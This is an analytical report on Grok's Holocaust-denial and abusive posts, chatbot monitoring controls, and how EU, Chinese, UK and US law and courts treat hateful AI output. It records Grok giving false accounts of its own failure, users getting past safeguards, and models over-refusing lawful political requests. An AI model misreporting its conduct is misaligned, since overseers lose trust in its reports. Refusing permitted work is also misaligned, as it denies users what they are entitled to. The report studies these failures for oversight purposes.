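On Monday, November 17, 2025, a user asked Grok about the Auschwitz gas chambers in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. Grok claimed in French that the plans showed facilities designed to disinfect against typhus with Zyklon B, and that the cyanide residues were too small for repeated gassings. Zyklon B is the cyanide-based pesticide that the Nazis used to murder people at Auschwitz. Engadget's *Authorities probe Holocaust denial responses from X's Grok* quotes a passage in which Grok also blamed a "cultural taboo" for discouraging critical study of the evidence.

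The post contained no slur or threat, and it mixed a fact with a lie. The Auschwitz Memorial told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the camp did use Zyklon B to disinfect clothing, but in separate, simple rooms. The SS's complete inventory of disinfection rooms, dated July 30, 1943, does not include the gas chambers. The argument about residues goes back to the discredited Leuchter Report, which relied on improperly collected samples. A reviewer who did not know this history could have mistaken the reply for an unusual but legitimate technical answer.

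Users reported the post, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025), and the Auschwitz Memorial publicly objected on November 19. The post was still visible at 6 p.m. GMT that day and had a million views, according to an AFP report in The Times of Israel, *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. By then it had been online for at least 42 hours. Engadget, citing The Guardian, says it stayed up for three days in all.

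xAI gave no explanation comparable to the one in July. The day after the original reply, Grok told a German-speaking user that the claim was false, that it came from a glitch due to "unfiltered training data", and that the post "was immediately deleted and corrected". AFP's timing contradicts the last part. In other replies, Grok denied making the claim at all. Grok's statements about its own failures are simply more output, so they are not good evidence of what xAI found or did.

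Readers could easily have mistaken these replies for official statements, because xAI had posted its July apology from the same account. X issued no clarification with the corrections, according to the Associated Press. Companies should publish such explanations from an account that the bot cannot use.

*Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), by the French rights groups LDH and SOS Racisme, argues instead that the reply was a predictable result of X's lack of moderation and of algorithms that favour hateful content and conspiracy theories. That may help explain why the post reached so many people, but not why Grok gave this answer, since many of its other replies rejected Holocaust denial. The surrounding thread may also have influenced the answer, as in July, but no published test establishes this.

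The Associated Press asked Grok about Auschwitz that Friday and got accurate answers. This does not show that xAI repaired anything, since a short test can easily miss a rare fault. A better test would repeat the question many times and recreate the thread, because Grok might answer differently beneath a Holocaust denier's post. French prosecutors added Grok's post to their existing investigation of X, which was still under way in April 2026, according to *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026).

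### Did xAI monitor Grok around the clock?

The monitoring promise that Gonzales summarised was too vague to verify. xAI could have fixed this by publishing which languages the monitors covered, how quickly they responded and whether they could switch off the bot themselves.

After the July incident, 14 senators and two House members asked Musk what checks xAI had introduced to stop unreviewed changes to the prompt. They also asked about testing before release and any warning signs xAI had missed, but not about the promised monitoring. Their letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, requested answers by August 11.

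The later incidents give some indication of how well any monitoring worked. The July update went live late at night, and xAI reported noticing bad replies the next morning. Someone may still have been watching overnight, since the worst replies may have started later. The November incident is stronger evidence against effective monitoring, because either nobody at xAI noticed a post with a million views, or someone noticed and did not remove it promptly.

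Having one person monitor posts around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, though other employees or contractors could have done the monitoring. At $20 an hour, this coverage would cost about $175,000 a year in wages, and one person could not read every language in which Grok posts.

A company could have a person check only the replies that reach 100,000 views. If the November post gained views at a steady rate, it would have reached that number within about seven hours. A check at that point could have prevented most of the later views.

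### March 2026: requests for "vulgar" posts

Grok produced more hateful posts in March 2026, after users began asking it for "vulgar" comments. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) reports that Sky News found profane and racist replies about Islam and Hinduism. Other replies insulted victims of football disasters. One falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. Manchester United reported posts about the 1958 Munich air crash to X, according to the British broadcaster LBC.

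This time users had openly asked Grok for abusive posts, so there may have been no faulty update to reverse. X would need to make Grok refuse such requests or block its replies. Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) cites Sky News's report that X's safety teams were urgently investigating. X deleted many of the posts but had not announced any change to Grok's protections when LBC published its report.

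One of Grok's replies to critics included the claim that the Hillsborough post was not hate speech because football fans are not a protected group. Under OpenAI's definitions, such abuse would probably count as harassment instead. A company that screened only for hate could miss the football posts even with a perfect classifier.

On March 9, British MPs questioned Wifredo Fernández of X about the posts (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*). At the same hearing, Emily Thornberry, chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the committee had struggled to find a representative of X in the UK and that one contact sounded like a bot (House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Oral evidence*). Fernández denied that it was a bot and offered to receive reports personally. They were discussing coordinated manipulation of the platform,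 but a museum or football club with an urgent complaint about Grok also needs to reach a person.

### A replacement model on "Nothing, Forever"

Replacing the model can also cause a failure. "Nothing, Forever" was an AI-generated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that streamed continuously on Twitch. In February 2023, Twitch suspended it for two weeks after its Jerry Seinfeld-like character made transphobic remarks in a stand-up routine.

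The show's creators, Mismatch Media, had been using OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci model. When an outage caused errors, they switched to Curie, a less sophisticated OpenAI model, which they blamed for the remarks. They decided to stop using Curie, according to WIN.gg. The Verge Today reports that they could not guarantee the show would never produce such remarks again.

Staff should test a backup model in advance with the same prompts and filters as the main one, because it is most likely to go live when they are busy with an outage. If it fails the test, it is better to let the show break or go silent than to risk broadcasting hateful output.

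### Which controls could have caught these failures

The judgements in this table are inferences from public accounts, and none of the companies has published enough about its controls to confirm them. Approval, testing and filtering can prevent a bad post, but an alert or a staffed review desk can usually only get it removed sooner.

| Failure | Approval of prompt changes | Test before release | Filter on posts | Alert on unusual output | Staffed review desk |
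|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly | Probably | Probably |
| Grok, May 2025 | Probably | Probably | Unlikely | Probably | Probably |
| Grok, July 2025 | Possibly | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Grok, November 2025 | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely | Probably |
| Grok, March 2026 | Unlikely | Probably | Probably, for open abuse | Probably | Probably |
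| "Nothing, Forever", 2023 | Unlikely | Probably | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly |

Approval would have helped most in May, if the software had blocked the prompt change until a second person signed off. A written policy alone would not have been enough, because xAI said the change had broken its policies. In July the faulty instructions arrived through a code update, so a review of only the published prompt could have missed them. A reviewer might also have approved the instruction to match a post's tone, because it sounds harmless if one doesn't consider hateful posts.

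Testing could have revealed that problem. A tester could have had the July version of Grok reply to a few antisemitic posts and compared its replies with the previous version's. In May, almost any question about baseball might have exposed the fault, but only if the person who made the change had run the test. Software can enforce testing by blocking the release of any version that has not passed.

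A filter would have been most useful against praise of Hitler in July and open abuse in March. It would probably have missed the May replies, which called "white genocide" a "highly debated" claim and contained no slurs. The French post might also have scored too low to block. If xAI did start screening Grok's posts for hate speech before they were published, as the July post said, the screening missed the Auschwitz reply four months later.

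An alert based on the number of flagged or repeated replies would have suited the May and July incidents, when the same fault affected many answers, but it would have missed the lone French post. Reviewers could have found that post through user reports or its view count, but only if one of them read French, recognised the old argument about cyanide and had permission to delete the post without waiting for an engineer.

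## What the law requires companies to monitor

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to study the risks they create and act on what they find, but European law does not require any of the controls in that table. The DSA lets these services choose their own filters, alerts and reviewers, and it forbids a general duty to monitor everything that a service transmits or stores for its users. But the duty to assess risks makes some monitoring unavoidable, because a company can hardly judge how much illegal hate speech its service spreads without looking.

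### The DSA's yearly cycle

These duties apply to very large online platforms, such as X, and very large online search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services, and the duties start four months after it notifies the company.

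The company first has to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its service's design, algorithms and use. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, children and people's wellbeing. Illegal hate speech is clearly covered, and lawful stereotypes may be too, because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right. The company must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

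It must then reduce the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The DSA text published by the Council of the European Union requires the company to send the risk assessment, the list of measures and the audit report to the Commission and a national regulator. The company must publish these documents within three months of receiving the audit. It may cut confidential passages from the public version but must give the regulators the full text.

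The company also needs compliance officers who are independent of its operations. The head of compliance reports directly to the company's management body and can't be removed without its approval. This could help with the problem, described earlier, that safety staff often answer to the executives who decide on releases.

Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including staff of non-profit groups, have a right to use data that is already public on the service. This helps them study Grok's posts on X, but not private chats.

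Platforms must also publish how many moderators they assign to each EU language, the moderators' qualifications and training, and the accuracy of the platforms' automated tools in each language. These figures could reveal neglected languages like those Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter. But the rule applies only to platforms, so a search engine can leave the figures out. Even a platform's figures may reveal little about a chatbot, because the DSA defines content moderation as dealing with material "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users.

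### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published by the Commission. ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation. As Search Engine Journal points out, designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

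Under the DSA, a service counts as a search engine only if it lets people search more or less the whole web. ChatGPT was hard to classify because it composes an answer instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that classification should depend on what the service does for its users. The Commission reached a similar result, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web.

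The Commission could examine Grok under the DSA because Grok is part of X, which the Commission had already designated. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, "as Grok is".

OpenAI's first transparency report is due about two months after its duties start, so around March 2027. Its risk assessment may become public much later, because the publication deadline depends on the audit. If the first audit takes a full year, OpenAI could wait until spring 2028 to publish the assessment, though the Commission will see it much earlier.

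### Chats that never search the web

Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. If a user asks for a short story and ChatGPT makes its greedy financier Jewish, the story comes entirely from the model. It is not yet clear whether the law requires OpenAI to assess the risk of such output.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Ordinary chats could still fall outside it, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine's main argument for including chats is that the DSA covers risks from a service's "related systems", and the chat function may be one.

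This argument seems strong for the model itself, because the same software produces search answers and other answers. A model that repeats an old antisemitic trope in a story may also repeat it when summarising a web page. The argument is weaker for the rest of the chat service, because OpenAI could argue that its story-writing features are as separate from search as Snapchat's private messages are from its public videos. Neither side can cite a court ruling on chatbots.

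Under a narrow reading, OpenAI could test how ChatGPT summarises extremist websites, report good results, and never examine the stories, role-play and advice in which *StereoTales* and other studies found bias. Vetted researchers might also have trouble getting data on those chats.

Even the broad reading covers only ChatGPT. The education company in the earlier example rents a model from Microsoft and has far fewer than 45 million users, so it has none of these duties for its tutoring chatbot, although the pupil may get the same hateful answer from the same model.

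### X's three reports on its own risks

X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none mentions Grok as a risk. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok and identified three variants of Grok. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system.

Her conclusion is hard to dispute for the Grok account that replies to posts, because those replies appear on X, X's users request them, and X's algorithms help to spread them. It is more debatable for a separate Grok app. Either way, the reports left out the July 2025 praise of Hitler and the French post about Auschwitz.

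Including Grok would not have guaranteed an honest assessment. Vergnolle found that one report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as low risk. X's users later used Grok to make at least 23,000 such images. A report on hateful output could understate the risk in the same way, so the auditor and the Commission need to see test results as well as ratings.

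The European Commission opened an investigation into X on January 26, 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform in the EU, and whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before launching them. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* adds that the Commission extended an older case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommendation system.

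The case began over sexualised images, and the Commission's announcement does not mention hateful text. But the term "illegal content" covers both, and a ruling that X had to assess Grok before launch would apply to everything Grok writes on the platform. The case was still open when Vergnolle wrote about it in December 2026.

Other cases suggest that a decision could take years. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on December 3, 2026. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for not assessing specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly, and for changing little over four annual reports. The Commission also wants Meta to give human reviewers enough training and resources to recognise scams.

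By the same standard, a chatbot company that reported hateful output as rare would still have to assess known problems such as coded insults, leading questions and weaker performance in some languages. It would also have to show what it had changed since the previous year.

The Commission has fined X once, for €120 million, after a two-year investigation that partly concerned its blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the decision in court with the support of the US government. If the Grok case also takes two years, X could publish two more risk reports before it learns whether they have to mention Grok.

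### Which systems need human oversight under the AI Act

The DSA regulates large services, whereas the EU's AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) regulates AI systems according to their intended use. The Act's main rule on human oversight, Article 14, applies only to "high-risk" systems, which must be designed so that people can oversee them during use (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*).

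The people overseeing the system must be able to monitor it, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. Article 14 also requires that they be made aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and circumstances. The law does not require a person to approve each output, except in some uses of biometric identification.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III. These include education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A general chatbot may fall outside all eight because its developer does not intend it for any of the listed uses.

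The earlier examples show how uneven the results can be. A system that ranks job applications is on the list, so the dialect bias that Kondapally and colleagues found would matter there. A tutoring chatbot is probably high-risk if it marks pupils' work or determines what they study next, but not if it only answers questions about history. The letting agent's chatbot is probably not high-risk either, because the list does not include ordinary private renting. It could treat applicants with Nigerian surnames worse without anyone having a duty under Article 14 to watch it. (Laws against discrimination may still apply.)

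Companies that deploy high-risk systems must assign oversight to competent, trained people and keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. OpenAI and Anthropic usually delete API records within 30 days, so a deployer that relied on its supplier's records would not have logs for the full six months.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 14 now takes effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

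### What the rules for general-purpose models add

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document it and give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. This could help the education company, which otherwise knows little about how its rented model behaves.

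Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including with hostile prompts. It must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so persistent bias against an ethnic group might qualify.

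In practice, hate speech is not a priority. A voluntary code published in July 2025 helps developers show that they comply with the law. It names four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, but have more freedom to decide which ones matter.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU may open investigations as early as December 2026 over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. These cases might establish how seriously developers have to take incident reports, but they are unlikely to clarify what developers owe people their chatbots demean.

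### Is it feasible to check hate speech before it appears?

Lawmakers could extend human oversight to AI systems that handle hate speech, but Dietrich (2024) argues in *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks* that people could realistically oversee such systems only by checking their overall performance after the fact. He writes about software that removes users' posts, so his argument applies only partly to chatbot output.

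He rejects having a person check every removal because large networks delete millions of posts a day and hurried reviewers would tend to approve whatever the software did. He also considers having people check only a selection. If the software selects the difficult cases, nobody oversees that choice, and software that handles irony badly may also fail to flag an ironic post as difficult. If users select cases by complaining, the sample may be biased, because people who distrust the company or do not know the procedure stay silent.

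Dietrich uses Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on the company's moderation decisions, to show how few cases a complaints process can handle. The board received about 20,000 cases when it started work in October 2020 and accepted six in the first three months. He therefore prefers the third method, in which independent experts regularly examine the whole system, using complaints as part of their evidence. They would look for patterns of error and have the software retrained. He accepts that this leaves some individual mistakes uncorrected.

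He is right that people cannot read everything a large chatbot writes. Reading 10 million answers in a day, at two minutes each, would take about 42,000 people. But his conclusion is too strong for answers that software has already narrowed down. In the earlier examples, a small team could read every answer that two checks had flagged, and a public bot needed a person to approve only about three replies a day. Social networks cannot do this because far more of what their users write is hateful.

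His objection to letting software choose the cases still applies. Advance review does nothing about hateful answers that both checks miss, which only sampling or complaints will reveal. A sensible law would therefore require both approval of flagged posts where a bot writes in public and regular independent checks on everything else.

Dietrich also wants the EU to treat software that removes hate speech as high-risk. That would probably take a new law, because the Commission can add uses to Annex III only within its eight existing areas, and moderation doesn't clearly fall within any of them. The European Parliament proposed adding social media recommendation systems, but negotiators dropped the idea in the final talks. Even if Annex III covered hate speech removal, a company could satisfy Article 14 largely by checking after the fact, as long as someone could step in. xAI was slow to shut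 Grok down in July 2025, and a ready stop button would have been more useful then than another report.

### Monitoring staff and test questions in China

China regulates output much more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 prohibits output that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, and requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and other traits. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. Providers must also accept complaints from the public.

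The details are in TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. It requires providers to employ monitoring staff in numbers that match the size of the service, but gives no ratio. These employees track official policy and complaints, and use what they learn to improve the output. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

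It also requires the provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including several forms of discrimination. People read the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a second test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

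The 90% pass rate cannot be compared with the running example, where only one answer in 100,000 is hateful, because the test questions are meant to provoke bad answers. The limit on wrong refusals is a good idea that European law lacks. However, a developer can train a model to pass fixed tests without making it behave well in ordinary use.

The larger objection is that Chinese providers must also screen for political content. Article 4 requires output to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits incitement to subvert state power, so the same staff, filters and test questions that catch ethnic hatred can also catch criticism of the government. A foreign regulator could copy the staffing duty and the sampling without copying those rules, but the same methods would work equally well for catching political criticism.

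### Britain's partial duty and America's lack of one

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The Act's priority offences include stirring up hatred over race, religion or sexual orientation. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom's codes recommend that higher-risk services have enough trained moderators.

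Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks and search engines, so it covers only some chatbots. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom said that the Act covers chatbots that search multiple websites, and services that let users share AI-generated text with one another. A chatbot that did neither fell outside the duties on illegal content. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend those duties to all chatbot providers.

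Unlike the EU's 2008 decision on hate speech, the Act addresses the lack of human intent behind a chatbot's words. A company judging whether a bot's post is illegal must consider the state of mind of the person assumed to control the bot. This gives reviewers a rule to apply, but it may not help much when a faulty update makes a bot praise Hitler against its operator's wishes.

US federal law imposes no general duty to monitor chatbots for hate speech, most of which the First Amendment protects from government restriction. State chatbot laws impose narrower duties. California's law on companion chatbots, for example, requires safeguards against encouraging suicide but not against encouraging hatred.

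Federal regulators are more worried about companies that interfere with their models' answers. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the premise speculative. The policy probably poses little risk to a company that publishes its hate speech rules, though the company might still hesitate to adjust how its model discusses race or religion.

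| Law | Who is covered | What they must monitor | Rules on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA (EU) | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Systemic risks, with a yearly audit | Platforms publish moderator numbers by language |
| AI Act (EU) | High-risk systems (from December 2027) and general-purpose models | High-risk systems in use; systemic risks of the most powerful models | Trained people oversee high-risk systems |
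| Interim Measures and related standards (China) | Generative AI services for the public | Illegal and discriminatory output, including by sampling | Enough monitoring staff for the size of the service |
| Online Safety Act (UK), as passed | Chatbots that search the web, and services for sharing text | Risk of illegal content | Codes recommend trained, adequate teams |
| Federal law (US) | No general duty | No general duty | None |

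### Do these duties suppress lawful speech?

A company that faces a large fine for missing hate speech, but no penalty for blocking a lawful answer, has a reason to block too much. For example, with the costs assumed in the earlier cost formula, a company without reviewers should block any answer that is more than 4.8% likely to be hateful.

A company that had only the fast classifier would therefore deliver the 10,090 answers it flags each day, because only 0.9% of them are hateful. If the threat of a fine made missing a hateful answer ten times as costly, the cut-off for blocking would fall to 0.5%, and the company would block all the flagged answers, 90 of them hateful and about 10,000 harmless. A second check would let most of the harmless answers through, but a small company might not pay for one.

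Chatbots have no right to free speech, so the free speech objection depends on the rights of their users. Dietrich says freedom of expression includes the right to learn about other people's views. A pupil who asks a chatbot about the 1930s and gets an error message loses part of that right, even though the law wasn't meant to block such questions.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI by asking them to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about places that restrict speech and 14% of those about more permissive places. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor lists Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey in the first group, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US in the second.

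The requests came from an Australian internet address and mostly went to computers in the United States, so the restrictive laws did not apply to them. Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a protest flyer about Thailand's king and mentioned the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that several AI companies it contacted did not immediately respond.

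This is a serious finding about political speech, but it is only indirect evidence against monitoring for hate. The researchers could not determine why the models were cautious. The cause may be training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions, and the models' own explanations are not reliable. The study also used few prompts and did not test hate speech. The UK was in the group that the models criticised more freely, even though it has both hate speech laws and the Online Safety Act. One would not expect this if duties to prevent hate speech made models avoid criticising governments.

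Researchers could better test the objection by asking models for lawful but contentious arguments about immigration or religion before and after a new duty takes effect, and comparing countries with and without the duty. They could use ChatGPT's designation for such a test by recording its refusals in several EU countries now and again after January 2027.

One reply from defenders of the duties is that companies overblock without any legal pressure, so repealing the DSA would not fix the problem. The Future of Free Speech, a research group, examined six leading AI systems in February 2024 and criticised excessively broad restrictions, long before the Commission designated ChatGPT. Twitch's filter blocked supportive sentences about gay people under the company's own rules.

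A second reply is that the laws also protect speech. The DSA counts harm to freedom of expression among the systemic risks, and the Online Safety Act requires companies to have particular regard to that freedom. This gives a wrong block more weight in the formula. If that weight also rose tenfold, the cut-off would return to 4.8%. But this works only if regulators check for wrong blocks as carefully as for missed hate, and the published cases so far mostly concern content that companies failed to stop.

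Dietrich adds that hate speech itself silences people, because members of the groups it attacks may stop taking part in public debate. This is a good reason to monitor a bot that posts under other people's messages, but a much weaker one for monitoring a private chat with one reader. It therefore supports stricter duties for Grok's public replies than for a tutoring chatbot.

The Oversight Board recommends that companies publish government requests that affect their models and tell users when a law or company policy has led to a refusal, including which country's law it was. Regulators could adopt that recommendation and add a limit on wrong refusals like the one in China's standard, measured on lawful questions that independent experts choose. Companies would then have to count wrong refusals as well as hateful outputs that they fail to block.

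## Who answers for hateful output after it has caused harm

A fine under the Digital Services Act goes into the EU's budget, so it doesn't help a man whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime. To get the words removed or claim compensation, he has to show that someone is legally responsible for them. This is hard when one company trained the model, another built it into a product, a third hosted the post and a user typed the question. Courts have begun to decide who is responsible, but mostly in defamation cases, and only some of their reasoning applies to hateful output.

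### One false reply, four parties

Suppose a local news company runs a bot that answers questions on a social network, using a model rented from a developer. A user replies to a report of a burglary and asks who did it. The bot makes up an accusation, naming a local imam as the leader of the gang responsible and adding that Muslims always shield their own criminals.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known | What it could have done |
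|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training | How often the model invents crimes or repeats stereotypes in tests | Retrain the model or warn its customers |
| Deployer (the news company) | System prompt, filters, and whether the bot posts in public | Its own test results and earlier complaints | Forbid accusations against named people, or have a person approve flagged replies |
| Platform | Whether the post stays up and how far it spreads | Usually nothing until someone reports the post | Remove the post soon after a report |
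| User | The question | What their own prompt asked for | Very little |

On these facts, the news company bears most of the responsibility. It decided to let the bot discuss crimes in public, and an instruction or a filter might have stopped the bot from accusing named people. The developer bears more responsibility if its tests had revealed the fault and it didn't disclose it, and less if the news company had switched off the developer's safeguards. If the news company had opted out of the developer's human review, it has little basis for blaming the developer's staff for missing the reply.

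Blame would shift if the facts were slightly different. If the imam had complained on Monday and the bot had repeated the accusation on Wednesday, the news company could no longer call the error unforeseen. If he had reported the post to the platform and it had stayed up for a week, the platform would share responsibility for the post reaching more people after his report.

The chain is much shorter for Grok. xAI trains the model and runs the account, and X, which belongs to the same group, hosts the posts, so neither company can plausibly blame a distant supplier.

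### Blaming the reviewer or the algorithm

If a reviewer had read the reply and let it through, dismissing that reviewer would not settle the matter, because some mistakes are certain. In the running example, reviewers read 286 flagged answers a day, of which 86 are hateful. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time will still pass about four of those 86 every day, and so would an equally good replacement. The news company can measure this error rate in advance, and it decides whether to pay for a second reader or allow more time for each answer.

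A reviewer deserves blame for approving answers without reading them or for ignoring a clear rule. Even then, employers are generally legally responsible for what their employees do at work. Their responsibility for contractors, who do much of this reviewing, is less certain.

Blaming "the algorithm" leaves the victim with nobody to sue, because software has no money and no legal personality. Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions after the chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The sum was only a few hundred dollars and the ruling does not bind other courts, but a larger claim seems unlikely to justify a different answer.

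### When it is fair to blame the user

The user in the example asked an ordinary question and did nothing wrong. It would be fair to blame someone who told the bot to accuse the imam, worked around its refusals and then shared the result. Someone who posts a hateful answer from a private chat has published it, and may be liable even though the bot wrote it.

In July 2026 xAI sued a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to create illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). A more critical article, *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, argues that xAI wants to present itself as the supplier of a neutral tool so that any liability falls on the user alone.

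Suing a deliberate abuser is reasonable, but winning would not prove that the safeguards were adequate. The argument for blaming the user is also weaker for hateful text. In March 2026, users got abusive posts from Grok simply by asking for "vulgar" ones. Those users were at fault, but so was the company, which could have prevented the abuse and instead let its public account publish whatever they requested.

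### The French case against X and xAI

The French investigation began before Grok denied the Holocaust, and most of it concerns other matters. A member of parliament and a senior official reported in January 2025 that someone might be using X's algorithm for foreign interference, according to the Paris public prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2025). In July the prosecutors assigned the case to the gendarmerie, a national police force.

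In November 2025, prosecutors widened the inquiry to include Grok's French post about the Auschwitz gas chambers. Three government ministers had filed a complaint, and the economy minister, Roland Lescure, said the post could amount to racist defamation and denial of crimes against humanity, as heise's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* reports. The rights groups LDH and SOS Racisme had also complained.

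On February 3, 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices with support from the EU police agency Europol. *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026) reports that prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on April 20 and called employees to appear as witnesses that week. Neither executive attended. On May 6 the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

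Parquet de Paris (2026) lists nine suspected offences in its statement on that step. One is denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok", as translated in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). The other eight concern child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes, the handling and extraction of data, the secrecy of correspondence, tampering with a data system, and running a platform for illicit transactions. A conviction on any of those eight would reveal little about who answers for hateful text.

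The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and X AI) under formal investigation. They proposed a summons first, then a warrant for anyone who failed to appear. Formal investigation means a judge considers the evidence serious enough to treat someone as a suspect. It is not a finding of guilt, and the judges may still drop the case.

X denies any wrongdoing. Hendrix writes that the company called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and that Musk called the search a "political attack". In July 2025, X had already accused prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. After the search, X described the case as one about algorithms and data extraction, in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *French police raid X offices, summon Musk in widening probe*. In these statements, X and Musk challenge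 the prosecutors' motives more than the specific claim about the Auschwitz post.

The better defence to that claim is probably lack of intent, since French criminal law generally requires intent for a conviction. Holocaust denial carries up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine in France, but a company is liable only for what its governing bodies or representatives do on its behalf, and nobody at xAI is known to have chosen Grok's words. The phrase "facilitated by" implies that Grok was an instrument, which leaves open who committed the denial. Yaccarino has a simpler defence to this charge because she left X in July 2025, four months before the post.

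The prosecution's best evidence may be what happened after the post appeared. The Auschwitz Memorial objected publicly on November 19, and the post was still visible that evening. If investigators find messages showing that a manager saw the complaint and decided to leave the post up, prosecutors could argue that the manager knowingly kept it online. If the complaint went unread, leaving the post up would look more like neglect, which would not easily support a charge that requires intent.

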